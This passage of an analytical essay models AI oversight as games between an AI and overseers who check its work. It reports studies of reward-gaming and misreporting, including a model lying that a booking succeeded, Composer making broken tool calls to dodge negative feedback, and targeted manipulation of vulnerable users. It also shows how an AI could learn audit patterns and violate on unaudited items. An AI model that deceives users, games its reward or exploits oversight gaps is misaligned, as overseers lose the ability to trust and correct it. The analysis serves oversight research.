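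A log can also cover overseers who check different amounts. Suppose 98% of them check 60% of the work and 2% check nothing. A model that can't tell them apart would act alone 41.2% of the time with everyone. One that can would act alone 40% of the time with the careful majority and always with the rest. The average is 41.2% in both cases, so a developer who monitors only the average would miss the difference.

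Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found this kind of targeting in language models. They retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained chat model, over several rounds. In each round, simulated users talked with the latest version and rated it thumbs up or thumbs down, and those ratings became the next batch of training data. In one setting, 2% of users in therapy-style conversations rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were no different from the original model's.

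When every simulated user gave feedback that could reward bad behaviour, harmful habits appeared within a few rounds. One assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool's output and gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so training favoured claiming that the booking had succeeded. Mixing in safety data did little to prevent harmful behaviour in the therapy-style setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the lying, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking.

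These simulated users followed a fixed rule and never became more suspicious, so the experiment doesn't show how long such behaviour would last once real people noticed it. Williams and colleagues did not test on real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a separate study in which training on annotators' ratings led models to mislead real people about factual and coding answers. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models on audience feedback in simulated sales, elections and social media, and also found that better performance came with more misaligned behaviour.

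Cursor's coding model, Composer, is trained on feedback from real users, and it learned to exploit two gaps in that feedback. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid negative feedback. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Without a fix, this second habit would have sharply reduced how often it edited code. Cursor began counting broken calls as failures and changed the reward for edits. In the scrutiny game, an AI does less alone when overseers check more, but Composer did less because of a gap in its reward. If an AI starts asking more often, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is responding to closer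 oversight.

### Why caution preserves old habits

Offline methods usually include a safeguard against actions that are rare in the log, because their estimated value rests on little data and could be far too high. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a method of this kind called conservative Q-learning. It learns an estimate $Q(x, a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $x$, by minimising

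$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[(Q(x,a) - \text{target})^2\right] + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(x,a')}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[Q(x,a)\right]\right)$.

The first term fits the estimate to the recorded reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. The sum in the second term covers every possible action and pushes all the estimates down, most strongly where they are high. The last expectation covers only actions in the log and pushes their estimates back up. Together, these leave rare actions with lower estimates than their recorded results would justify. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

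This can tie an AI to its overseers' old habits. Suppose overseers used to check 80% of the work, and the model learned to act alone only 20% of the time. They now check 30%, so the AI's best response is $a = 0.7$. But the latest log comes from the old model, which chose $a = 0.2$ in 95% of cases and $a = 0.7$ in the other 5%. At the new checking rate, the payoffs are 0.120 for $a = 0.2$ and 0.245 for $a = 0.7$. If we treat this as a single decision between the two actions, the penalised estimate ranks $a = 0.2$ higher whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.026. If $a = 0.7$ made up only 1% of the log, the threshold would fall to about 0.005. If it made up half, no penalty would reverse the ranking.

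In this example, the recorded rewards are current because they all come from the period of lighter checking, but the action frequencies still reflect what earlier overseers trained the model to do. A cautious method therefore keeps the AI close to its earlier behaviour even after the overseers who shaped it have changed. This protects overseers who relax, because the AI is slower to take advantage of them. The same caution would also slow the AI's response if overseers became stricter and the log contained few examples of restraint.

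Training on data from the current model reduces the problem. Jackson and colleagues give this as one reason for Composer's short cycle and warn that using data from other versions makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

### Retraining on decisions the AI helped to make

In many workplaces, the log contains people's decisions, such as a doctor's diagnoses, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. Once the model is in use, people's later decisions depend partly on its suggestions. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, modelled a firm that retrains its model on such decisions without seeing the correct answers.

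Their theory uses a function that maps a model's quality to the quality of the decisions people make with its suggestions. If the firm copies those decisions perfectly, the next model has the same quality as the decisions. The process stops at a stable point, where people with the model do as well as the model alone. If people improve on the model at every level of quality, each version is at least as good as the last until the process reaches a stable point. If they always make its answers worse, quality falls until it settles. If people improve on the model at some levels of quality and make its answers worse at others, there may be several stable points. The firm can't tell which one it has reached, because it measures each model only by its agreement with people.

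Sühr and colleagues estimated part of this function with the knapsack problem, in which people choose from 18 items to get the highest total value within a weight limit. A computer can find the best answer, so they could score every solution as a percentage of the best possible value. Participants had three minutes for each of ten problems, and the analysis included 1,289 of the 1,408 people who completed the study. Some received suggestions from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

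| Condition | Model's average score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | none | 90.9% |
| Weakest model | 72% | 89.4% |
| Strongest model | 92% | 92.6% |

People improved greatly on the weakest model, but they did slightly worse with it than people who had no help, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. The improvement on the strongest model was too small to distinguish from zero, so Sühr and colleagues treat about 92% as a stable point. If the improvement falls on a straight line between the results for the weakest and strongest models, a model that starts at 72% would reach 89% after one round of retraining and 92% after two, with almost no change after that.

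People could see the total value of their own solution and the suggested one, but they sometimes submitted the worse of the two. They followed better models' suggestions more often, but the suggestions they rejected from those models were also more likely to be better than their own solutions. If people had always submitted the better solution, the stable point would have been higher. Bonuses made no measurable difference among people who had no suggestions, whose average scores were between 88.6% and 90% at every level of pay.

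The six models in the experiment were trained on optimal solutions, not on earlier participants' answers, and the sequence of retraining is a projection from one round of data. The projection also assumes that the firm can copy people's decisions perfectly, which would be difficult with messier tasks. The experiment is good evidence about how people use suggestions of varying quality, but weaker evidence about where repeated retraining would settle.

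For oversight, the stable point resembles the performatively stable models described earlier. When people's corrections no longer improve the answers on average, the log contains little disagreement to learn from. This is true whether the answers are right or people have come to accept the AI's mistakes.

### Learning the overseers' reaction

To learn how overseers react, a developer needs records of varied AI behaviour and the scrutiny that followed each kind. Suppose earlier versions acted alone 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and overseers eventually checked 20%, 40% and 60% of their work, respectively. The AI's payoffs would be 0.14, 0.16 and 0.06. A quadratic curve through these points peaks where the AI acts alone a third of the time ($a = 1/3$), which is the AI-led outcome.

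The AI's behaviour must also have varied for reasons unrelated to scrutiny. If overseers' checking varied from month to month with their workload and the AI had time to adapt, the log would show $a = 1 - s$. A developer who mistook this for the overseers' reaction would conclude that they check less when the AI does more alone. The predicted payoff would then be $a^2/2$, which is highest when the AI never asks. If that AI were deployed, overseers would check everything and the payoff would be −0.5 instead of the predicted 0.5. Randomly assigning versions of the AI to overseers would avoid this mistake, but a large log without such variation would not.

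Hong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an AI trained offline can learn to influence people. They used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a game in which two players collect ingredients, cook soup and deliver it. The training data came entirely from people playing with each other. In 20 recordings of 1,200 steps, both played the ordinary game. In five more, one player was also told to move ingredients to counters, and the other didn't know about this extra task. They then changed the scoring so that, for example, a soup earned double if the AI's human partner delivered it.

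None of the recordings showed anyone successfully steering a partner toward the new goal, but some showed separate steps of doing so. One might show a player putting a plate on a counter, and another might show a player picking up a nearby plate and serving soup with it. The reward for serving soup raises the estimated value of having a plate near the partner, and so the value of putting one there. The trained AI left a plate near its partner, who dropped an onion and served the soup. The penalty on rare actions doesn't prevent this, because each step is familiar from the recordings even though the combination is new.

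Ten people played with the trained agents, in 30 games of 400 steps for each layout and method. The offline method earned more than two imitation methods and a method trained in a simulator. The partners also earned more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence of influence, because players must cook a soup before they can deliver anything.

A second experiment tested whether the AI could change its partner's strategy. The AI learned to summarise its recent history with the partner by predicting what would happen next, and it chose its actions partly from that summary. When tomato soup was worth double, it blocked its partner's path to the onions and stopped once the partner headed for tomatoes. It outperformed agents that ignored the partner's behaviour. All the methods did about equally well with a scripted partner that always picked up onions and so couldn't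 be influenced. The AI's gains with people therefore probably came from changing what they did. Unlike in the plate experiment, one player in each recording knew about the bonus, so the training data included attempts at influence.

The partners reacted within a single game, whereas overseers may change how they check only after weeks with a new model. To learn from that change, a developer has to link it to the model version that caused it and credit that version with the result. According to Jackson and colleagues, most Composer users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. A reward based on those responses would miss a programmer who gradually stops reading the code. In the scrutiny game, if training includes only a fraction $k$ of the overseers' reaction, the AI and its overseers settle at $a = s = 1/(2 + k)$. This is 0.40 when training includes half the reaction and 0.48, close to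 the Nash outcome, when it includes a tenth.

Williams and colleagues offer a small test of this in language models. In one of their settings, a user asks whether to try something harmful, acts on the advice, and rates the model later in the conversation. The simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice, so training produced a model that left out the drawbacks and made users more likely to choose it. Training had therefore captured the user's reaction over two turns. When Williams and colleagues extended training to as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They think their training method was too unstable at that length, so the result is weak evidence of what better methods would learn over long periods.

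### Selecting among finished candidates

Selection can favour versions of an AI that change people's behaviour, even when each version learns only from immediate rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* using population-based training, in which several learners train in parallel and copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20% at regular intervals. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it didn't exist. Offline training is a common way to hide the incentive to influence users, but they describe this approach as potentially brittle because a change elsewhere in the training process may reveal the incentive.

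One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step. The learners had a discount factor of zero, so each update counted only the current reward and should have taught them to defect. Learners trained alone with ordinary gradient updates almost always defected. Learners in population-based training often cooperated, particularly when populations were large and the intervals between rounds of selection were short.

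Selection can favor cooperation even when each selection step looks at only one reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward includes the delayed benefit. A selection test can therefore be short and still count a version's influence on people, as long as those people have already been using that version. Cooperation can also persist without selection. A simple value-learning method with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, because it also picked up the link between its current and previous actions.

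They then simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked their recommendations visited less often. A population of 20 recommenders, with selection every ten steps, became accurate sooner than recommenders trained alone. It also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't take advantage of it. Because the simulation was designed so that recommendations would change users, it shows that selection can strengthen such an effect but doesn't estimate its size in real products.

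The scrutiny game shows what a developer would select. Suppose training on the same log, at $s = 1/2$, produces five candidates that differ by chance. The developer gives each one to a separate group of overseers:

| Unchecked action $a$ | AI's payoff while scrutiny is still 1/2 | AI's payoff after overseers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.140 |
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.165 |
| 0.4 | 0.120 | 0.160 |
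| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.060 |

A brief test picks $a = 0.5$, the Nash outcome, and a long one picks $a = 0.3$. If the developer kept making small variations on the long test's winner, the versions would approach the AI-led outcome at 1/3. Each group of overseers here reacts to its own version, unlike the earlier teams that shared one model, so an ordinary comparison between groups can measure the reaction.

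Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through different copies of the environment, so that when one learner changed its surroundings, another received the benefit. In the scrutiny game, overseers would move between versions before their habits could affect the scores. Every candidate would then face the same average scrutiny, and selection would favour the best response to that average, as in the table's middle column. In the simple tests, rotation reduced cooperation to nearly the level of learners trained without selection, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation did not work well in the news simulation, so it may not be reliable with real users.

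OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is an example of selection on user behaviour in a real product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers created many versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They tested these on some users, who preferred one version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. A team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought this version flattered users and prolonged conversations too much, but OpenAI released it on 25 April. Users complained almost immediately, and the company began withdrawing it three days later.

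The test captured some of the users' reaction, since whether they return the next day depends on how the last conversation went, but it evidently missed other parts. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Training also contributed, so this case can't isolate the effect of selection. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the combined changes weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Some of the sycophancy may predate feedback training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, although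 that finding did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

A longer test might not have favoured a version that was better for users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. Selecting versions to meet that goal would favour any lasting change in habits that brought people back, including growing dependence on the chatbot.

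## Whether the slower side gains by leading

In the scrutiny game, the overseer gains by leading, but she gains more by following. Her cost is 0.375 at the Nash equilibrium, 0.333 when she leads and 0.278 when the AI side leads. The AI side also does best when it leads, with a payoff of 0.167, compared with 0.125 at Nash and 0.056 as the follower. Both sides would therefore prefer the AI side to lead, which means the developer changes the AI slowly and judges each version after overseers have adapted to it.

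A leader never does worse than at Nash if the follower has a single best response to each choice, because the leader can always play its Nash action, but the follower may do worse. An overseer who leads checks more, which lowers the AI's payoff, while an AI side that leads holds back, which benefits the overseer. The overseer does better when the AI side leads, however burdensome reviewing is. If the effort of reviewing is $cs^2/2$ instead of $s^2/2$, her loss is $c(c+2)/(c+2)^2$ when she leads and $c(c+1.5)/(c+2)^2$ when the AI side leads, and the second is lower for every positive $c$.

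### When people manipulate less because they lead

Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression. A decision-maker predicts an outcome from people's features, and people shift their features to get a higher prediction. Suppose the true coefficients have length 1, the model uses a fraction $\theta$ of them, and people shift their features by $m$ in the direction the model rewards. People then gain $m\theta$, and the decision-maker's loss above the unavoidable noise is

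$\frac{1}{2}\left[(1-\theta)^2 + m^2\theta^2\right]$.

If the decision-maker leads and people can shift by at most 2, they respond to any positive $\theta$ by shifting the full 2. The decision-maker's best choice is then $\theta = 1/5$, which leaves it with a loss of 0.40 and people with a gain of 0.4.

If the people lead, they know that the decision-maker will respond with $\theta = 1/(1+m^2)$, giving the features less weight the more people manipulate them. Their gain is $m/(1+m^2)$, which is largest at $m = 1$, so they manipulate at half the level they choose when the decision-maker leads. The decision-maker responds with $\theta = 1/2$, its loss falls to 0.25, and the people's gain rises to 0.5. The decision-maker gets no benefit from leading here, because the outcome when it leads, $\theta = 1/5$ and $m = 2$, is also a Nash equilibrium.

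The difference disappears if the largest possible shift is 1 or less, because people who lead then have no reason to shift less than the maximum. The same pattern appeared in the logistic regression simulations, where only people with a negative label could shift their features. With a maximum shift of 2, both sides did clearly better with the people leading when 10% or 50% of people had positive labels. With 90% positive labels, or a maximum shift of 1, the two equilibria were the same. Zrnic and colleagues then replaced the limit with a penalty that grew with the size of the shift. The decision-maker still did better as the follower when the penalty was small, but this advantage disappeared when the penalty was large and 90% of labels were positive.

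Zrnic and colleagues leave open how far this result extends beyond linear and logistic regression where the people have simple goals. In both their examples and the scrutiny game, the side whose excesses do the damage leads, and it benefits from restraint. Zrnic and colleagues also point out that in a zero-sum game following is never worse than leading, since the follower can choose after seeing the leader's move.

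### Slow and fast species

Biologists have asked the same question about pairs of species that evolve at different rates. When one species lives at the other's expense, as a parasite does, they generally expect faster evolution to help, which they call the Red Queen effect. In a mutualism, both species benefit but each would like the larger share. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that the slower species in a mutualism is likely to get more than its share. They explain that a slowly evolving species can commit to threats because it cannot change quickly.

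Each side in their model can be selfish or generous. In an oversight version, the two sides might be a coding assistant and its reviewers, and the selfish choice would be to let the other side write the tests. If one side is selfish and the other generous, the selfish side gets 2 and the generous side gets 1. If both are selfish, nobody writes tests and both get 0. If both are generous, they duplicate some of the work and each gets $k$, a value between 0 and 2. There are two stable outcomes, and in each, only one side writes the tests.

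*Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (Max Planck Society, 2003) explains how speed affects which outcome two species reach. If most pairings are selfish on both sides, the faster species becomes generous first, since a small share is better than nothing, and the slower species gets the larger share. If most pairings are generous on both sides, the faster species becomes selfish first and gets the larger share.

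We can work out how often each happens when one population is very much faster. Suppose a fraction $x$ of the slow population is selfish. The fast population does better by being generous whenever $x$ is above $(2-k)/(3-k)$, and it settles on one choice or the other before $x$ has moved far. The slow population then adapts to that choice. So if all starting points are equally likely, the slow side ends up with its preferred outcome in a share

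$1/(3-k)$

of cases. This is two thirds when $k = 3/2$ but only 40% when $k = 1/2$. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, note the same dividing line in Bergstrom and Lachmann's model, in which slowness helps only if $k$ is above 1. They regard cases with $k$ below 1 as the true mutualisms, because both sides then prefer either stable outcome to a mismatch. Starting points may not be equally likely, though. The Max Planck Society's account adds that a species grows best where it is selfish and its partner generous, so most individuals probably come from selfish groups, which favours the slower side.

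This is a weaker advantage than a leader has, because the slow side doesn't pick its preferred outcome and benefits only if it happens to start on the right side of the line. *From friend to foe and back*, which models species that can shift between helping and harming each other, likewise finds that relative speed changes which starting points lead to each resting point, but not where the resting points are.

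Damore and Gore (2011), in *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions*, found something closer to real leadership. In their model, each host interacts only with its own population of symbionts, the smaller organisms that live with it. If the symbionts evolve much faster than the host, the result is the same as in a sequential game where the host moves first. Natural selection acts on how well each type of host does after its symbionts have adapted to it, so no host has to anticipate their reaction.

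Moving first helps the host in a mutualism but hurts it when the two species are opponents. Suppose a host has two defences, and its parasite wins if it matches the one in use. If both choose at random, each wins half the time. A host that keeps the same defence for many parasite generations loses every time.

#### What makes a population slow

A population can be slow because its generations are long, because mutations are rare, because natural selection acts weakly on it, or because it is small. Veller and colleagues varied these one at a time in a model of finite populations. For the mutualism game, they found that the following side does better:

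| Source of the speed difference | $k = 1/2$, short run | $k = 1/2$, long run | $k = 3/2$, short run | $k = 3/2$, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | Faster | Almost no effect | Slower | Almost no effect |
| Mutation rate | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Strength of selection | Faster | Slower | Slower | Faster |
| Population size | Faster | Slower | Slower | Faster |

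In the long run, rare mutations occasionally move the populations from one stable outcome to the other. Generation time and mutation rate have almost no effect on how the populations divide their time between the two outcomes, because a population that changes more often is usually the first to reach a stable outcome and also the first to leave it. Selection strength has a large effect. With 100 individuals on each side and $k = 3/2$, raising one population's selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16 increased the time spent in its preferred outcome, relative to time in the other population's preferred outcome, by 35%. With $k = 0.8$, the same change reduced this relative time by 30%. Varying mutation rates and generation times over ten orders of magnitude had smaller effects.

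When $k$ is small, the two sides usually move from one outcome to the other through a period when both are selfish. The side with the smaller share must first become selfish and lose what it had, until the other side gives way. A population under weak selection responds less to its own losses, so it is more likely to drift into this loss and end up with the larger share.

For an AI and its overseers, generation time resembles the time between each side's updates, and the strength of selection resembles how reliably each update follows the payoffs. If the long-run results applied, retraining more often would probably do little to help a developer. But Veller and colleagues estimate that even small populations take about 1,000 to 10,000 generations to reach the long run in this game, and that large ones under strong selection may take far longer. If each deployment counts as a generation, a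 model retrained every month would need more than 80 years. The short-run results are therefore probably the relevant ones for oversight, and in those results both generation time and the starting point matter.

Other features of the game can outweigh speed. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) models a game in which members of two species share the work of producing a benefit, and one species evolves at an eighth of the other's rate. Without any extra reward for cooperating, the faster species got the larger share, but once the reward passed a threshold, the slower one did. Even at equal speeds, the species with fewer participants in each interaction received more. A single developer facing many overseers might have a similar advantage, though the analogy is loose.

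The evidence is more consistent for opponents. Veller and colleagues found that every source of faster evolution helps in the long run when one side's gain is the other's loss. However, *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* gives numerical examples in which either the predator or the prey can be ahead.

### An audit game in which both sides want to lead

The scrutiny game made following attractive to the overseer, but a small change in what is at stake reverses this. Suppose an AI either complies with a rule or violates it on each item of work, and an overseer decides whether to audit that item. These payoffs are invented:

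| | AI complies | AI violates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | Overseer −1, AI 0 | Overseer −3, AI −4 |
| Overseer doesn't audit | Overseer 0, AI 0 | Overseer −10, AI 1 |

As with Agarwal and colleagues' solver and auditor, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides choose at random in the Nash equilibrium. When she audits with probability $q$, a violation earns the AI $(1-q) - 4q$ on average, which is zero at $q = 1/5$. When the AI violates with probability $p$, auditing gives her $-1 - 2p$ and not auditing gives her $-10p$, which are equal at $p = 1/8$. At these equilibrium probabilities, her average payoff is −1.25.

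Now suppose she commits to auditing a random 20% of items, so that the AI gains nothing on average from a violation. If the AI complies when indifferent, her payoff is −0.2, all of it from needless audits, but if it violates, her payoff is −8.6. In practice she would audit slightly more, perhaps 21%, so that the AI prefers to comply, and her payoff would be −0.21.

| Outcome | Audit rate | Violation rate | Overseer's payoff | AI's payoff |
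|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 20% | 12.5% | −1.25 | 0 |
| Overseer-led | 20% | 0% | −0.20 | 0 |
| AI-led | 0% | 12.5% | −1.25 | 0.125 |

The AI-led outcome assumes that the overseer doesn't audit when she is indifferent. The AI side then keeps violations just rare enough that she gains nothing by auditing. Each side does best by leading, so both might slow down to become the leader, as Zrnic and colleagues describe.

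The overseer audits at the same rate at Nash as when she leads, but the AI behaves differently because of what she would do if violations stopped. At Nash, she audits only because the AI violates often enough to make it worthwhile. When she leads, she keeps auditing even though she never finds a violation. An organisation that judges auditors by how many violations they find would count this as failure and would probably cut the audits.

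Harsher penalties help the overseer only if she leads. If the AI's penalty for a caught violation were 9 instead of 4, the Nash audit rate would fall to 10%, but the AI would still violate on an eighth of the items and the overseer would still get −1.25. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern with their solver and auditor. If the overseer led, the harsher penalty would improve her payoff from −0.2 to −0.1.

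Her advantage also depends on the AI not knowing which items she will audit. If it can tell, it complies on the audited fifth and violates on the rest, and her payoff is $0.2 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times (-10) = -8.2$. If it can tell for only a fraction $r$ of the items, her payoff is $-0.2 - 8r$, which is worse than her Nash payoff once $r$ is above about 13%. If it can always tell, her best choice is to audit everything, for a payoff of −1. The models that Williams and colleagues trained learned to single out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful behaviour, so an AI might also learn from training a pattern in which items get audited.

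### Slowness, patience and commitment

Calling the slower side the leader conflates three properties that an overseer can have separately. She is slow if her behaviour changes little between the AI's updates. She is patient if she gives distant results nearly as much weight as immediate ones. She is committed if she keeps to a choice even when another would serve her better at the moment.

Slowness alone doesn't let an overseer gain by leading, since she still drifts to Nash if she takes the AI's present behaviour as given. Patience can prevent this. Suppose the scrutiny game is at the overseer-led outcome and she considers relaxing from $s = 2/3$ to $s = 1/3$. She gains 0.056 until the AI adapts. If the pair then settles at Nash, she loses 0.042 in every later epoch compared with holding firm. Two later epochs are enough to outweigh the gain, and with a discount factor above about 0.57,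 she would hold firm. If the developer retrains every three months, an overseer whose manager judges her on this quarter's workload has a reason to relax, but one who has to answer for the whole year doesn't. How quickly she can change doesn't affect this calculation.

#### Earning a reputation

In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed how a patient player can get a leader's payoff without any binding commitment. She faces a series of opponents who each care only about the current round but know what she did in earlier ones. The opponents must also think there is some chance, however small, that she is the kind of player who always takes a particular action.

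In the audit game, suppose successive AI systems initially believe there is a 1% chance that the overseer always audits. An AI violates only if it thinks the probability of an audit is below 20%. If she audits that violation, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she always audits at least fivefold, to more than 5%. A second audited violation raises it to more than 25%, and after that no violation is worthwhile. So if she keeps auditing, she faces at most two violations, however long the game lasts, and her average payoff approaches −1, compared with −1.25 at Nash. She needs patience because each audit takes effort now, while the reputation benefits her only later.

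Fudenberg and Levine later extended the argument to random behaviour, which would let the overseer get close to −0.2 by auditing a fifth of the items. Opponents would then need more evidence, since it takes many items to distinguish a 20% audit rate from a 10% one. The argument is weaker if the opponent is also patient, because it might accept some losses to test whether the overseer will give up.

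A model trained on logs is short-sighted in roughly the way this theory requires, because it fits its behavior to the scrutiny recorded in those logs. But it is unclear what it would mean for the model to start with a 1% belief that the overseer always audits. Results about no-regret learners avoid this difficulty because they assume nothing about the learner's beliefs.

#### Playing against a learner

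In 2019, Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan proved that a player who knows the game can get close to a leader's payoff against any no-regret learner, by repeating the leader's best strategy. Against some common types of learner, she can sometimes do better by changing her strategy over time.

If an AI chooses whatever would have earned the most over its whole history, an overseer can audit the first 100 items and then stop. Violating on all 100 would have earned the AI −400. Each unaudited item adds 1 to that total, so the AI keeps complying for another 400 items. The overseer has then audited 100 of 500 items, and her average payoff is −0.2, the same as if she had audited a random fifth throughout. But she would see perfect behaviour for 400 items with no auditing, and she might conclude that the audits had never been necessary.

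This AI changes slowly because each new item makes little difference to a long history, but it is still the follower. A side that is slow because it averages over the past doesn't become a leader, and a faster opponent who understands how it learns can exploit the delay.

In the scrutiny game, the overseer can do better by changing strategy than by leading with a fixed one. Suppose the developer trains each model only on the previous epoch's log. If the overseer alternates between checking everything and checking nothing, each model is trained for the opposite of what it faces. The AI always acts alone when she checks everything and never does when she checks nothing. Her cost alternates between 0.5 and 0, and the average of 0.25 is lower than her cost in any of the game's three equilibria. The advantage disappears if the log covers the last two epochs. The AI then acts alone half the time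 in both, and her average cost is 0.5, which is worse than at Nash. Overseers rarely know exactly how far back a developer's log goes, so this strategy would be risky.

#### A rule that stays in place

Commitment can take the form of a rule, as it did for the machines in Chasnov and colleagues' experiments. *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2004) models a slow host and fast symbionts, each of which can give up some of its own payoff to help the other. The host follows a rule that sets its help according to how much each symbiont helps. If full help lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 4, a symbiont gains by helping fully when the host returns more than a quarter of its possible help. The host's best rule is therefore to return just over a quarter for full help. The host then gets about 3.75 and the symbiont barely more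 than zero, whereas each would have got 3 if both had helped fully.

Frean and Abraham simulated 100 hosts with 25 symbionts each, and the symbionts went through 25 generations every time a new host replaced an old one. Most hosts adopted this miserly rule, and the symbionts' average payoff stayed below a tenth of the hosts'. When neither side could respond to the other, both stopped helping. Both also stopped helping when each host responded to the average of its symbionts instead of to each one.

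Slowness keeps the host's rule in place long enough for the symbionts to adapt to it, but the host gains only because its help depends on what each symbiont does. An overseer who reacts to a vendor's general reputation, and treats every version and action alike, is like the host that responds to an average. Her reactions would do little to make training favour one version or action over another. The model also assumes that symbionts can't leave their host. Frean and Abraham compare this with employment, where an employer who offers too little can lose workers who are able to find other jobs. A developer with plenty of other customers could likewise ignore a demanding overseer.

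#### What a habit provides

An overseer who checks the AI's work out of habit adapts slowly, but she isn't necessarily patient. She may not be thinking about how the AI will behave next year. If she notices the effort of checking but not the faults she misses, she will probably check less over time.

A habit works like a commitment while it lasts, because the overseer won't relax when the AI behaves well. But she hasn't chosen her level of checking with the AI's reaction in mind. If she habitually checks two thirds of the work, she gets the overseer-led outcome by luck. If she habitually checks one third, the AI will act alone two thirds of the time and her cost will be 0.5. In the AI-led outcome she also checks one third, but her cost is only 0.278, because the AI side knows that she would check more if it acted alone more often. The overseer's best outcome in the scrutiny game therefore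 depends on her being responsive, which a strong habit prevents.

Habits are also often predictable. A reviewer who audits a fifth of the items may always pick the first few of the morning or the longest ones. Her audit rate is what the leader's strategy requires, but a model that learned the pattern could reduce her payoff to −8.2. If software picked the same number of items at random and the AI couldn't tell which, her payoff would be −0.2.

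## How fast human overseers change

How fast an overseer changes depends on what we measure. Her trust in the AI (how well she expects it to do), her scrutiny and her corrections (rejecting the work, editing it or stopping the AI partway) can each change at a different speed. Her opinion of the AI can change in an afternoon, for example, while her working habits last for months.

Developers who carefully review the code an AI agent writes may still approve its other actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, which run commands and read files as well as write code. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Among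 developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey collected self-reports at a single moment, so it can't show how fast anything changed. But how carefully developers read code, or how much they know about the risks, would be a poor guide to how closely they check actions.

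### Trust after successes and failures

One common model treats trust as a running tally. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust after each task with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1. Its mean is

$\hat{t} = \dfrac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$.

Each success adds $w^s$ to $\alpha$, and each failure adds $w^f$ to $\beta$. The starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the person's attitude before she has seen any results.

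The model was tested on 39 people who worked with four simulated drones that looked for threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials, in a session of about an hour. The model was given each person's first ten reports and then one report in every ten. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

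Guo and Yang show the fitted weights as distributions across participants, and for most people the weight on failures was larger. To illustrate the model, they use weights of 50 for a failure and 20 for a success, which are not fitted values. With those weights, an overseer whose trust is 0.8 needs ten successes to recover from one failure. The general formula is

$\text{successes needed} = \dfrac{w^f}{w^s} \cdot \dfrac{\hat{t}}{1 - \hat{t}}$.

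Because of the second factor, a failure lowers trust more when trust is high, even for someone who weighs successes and failures equally. At a trust of 0.8, she would need four successes to recover from one failure, and at 0.95 she would need 19.

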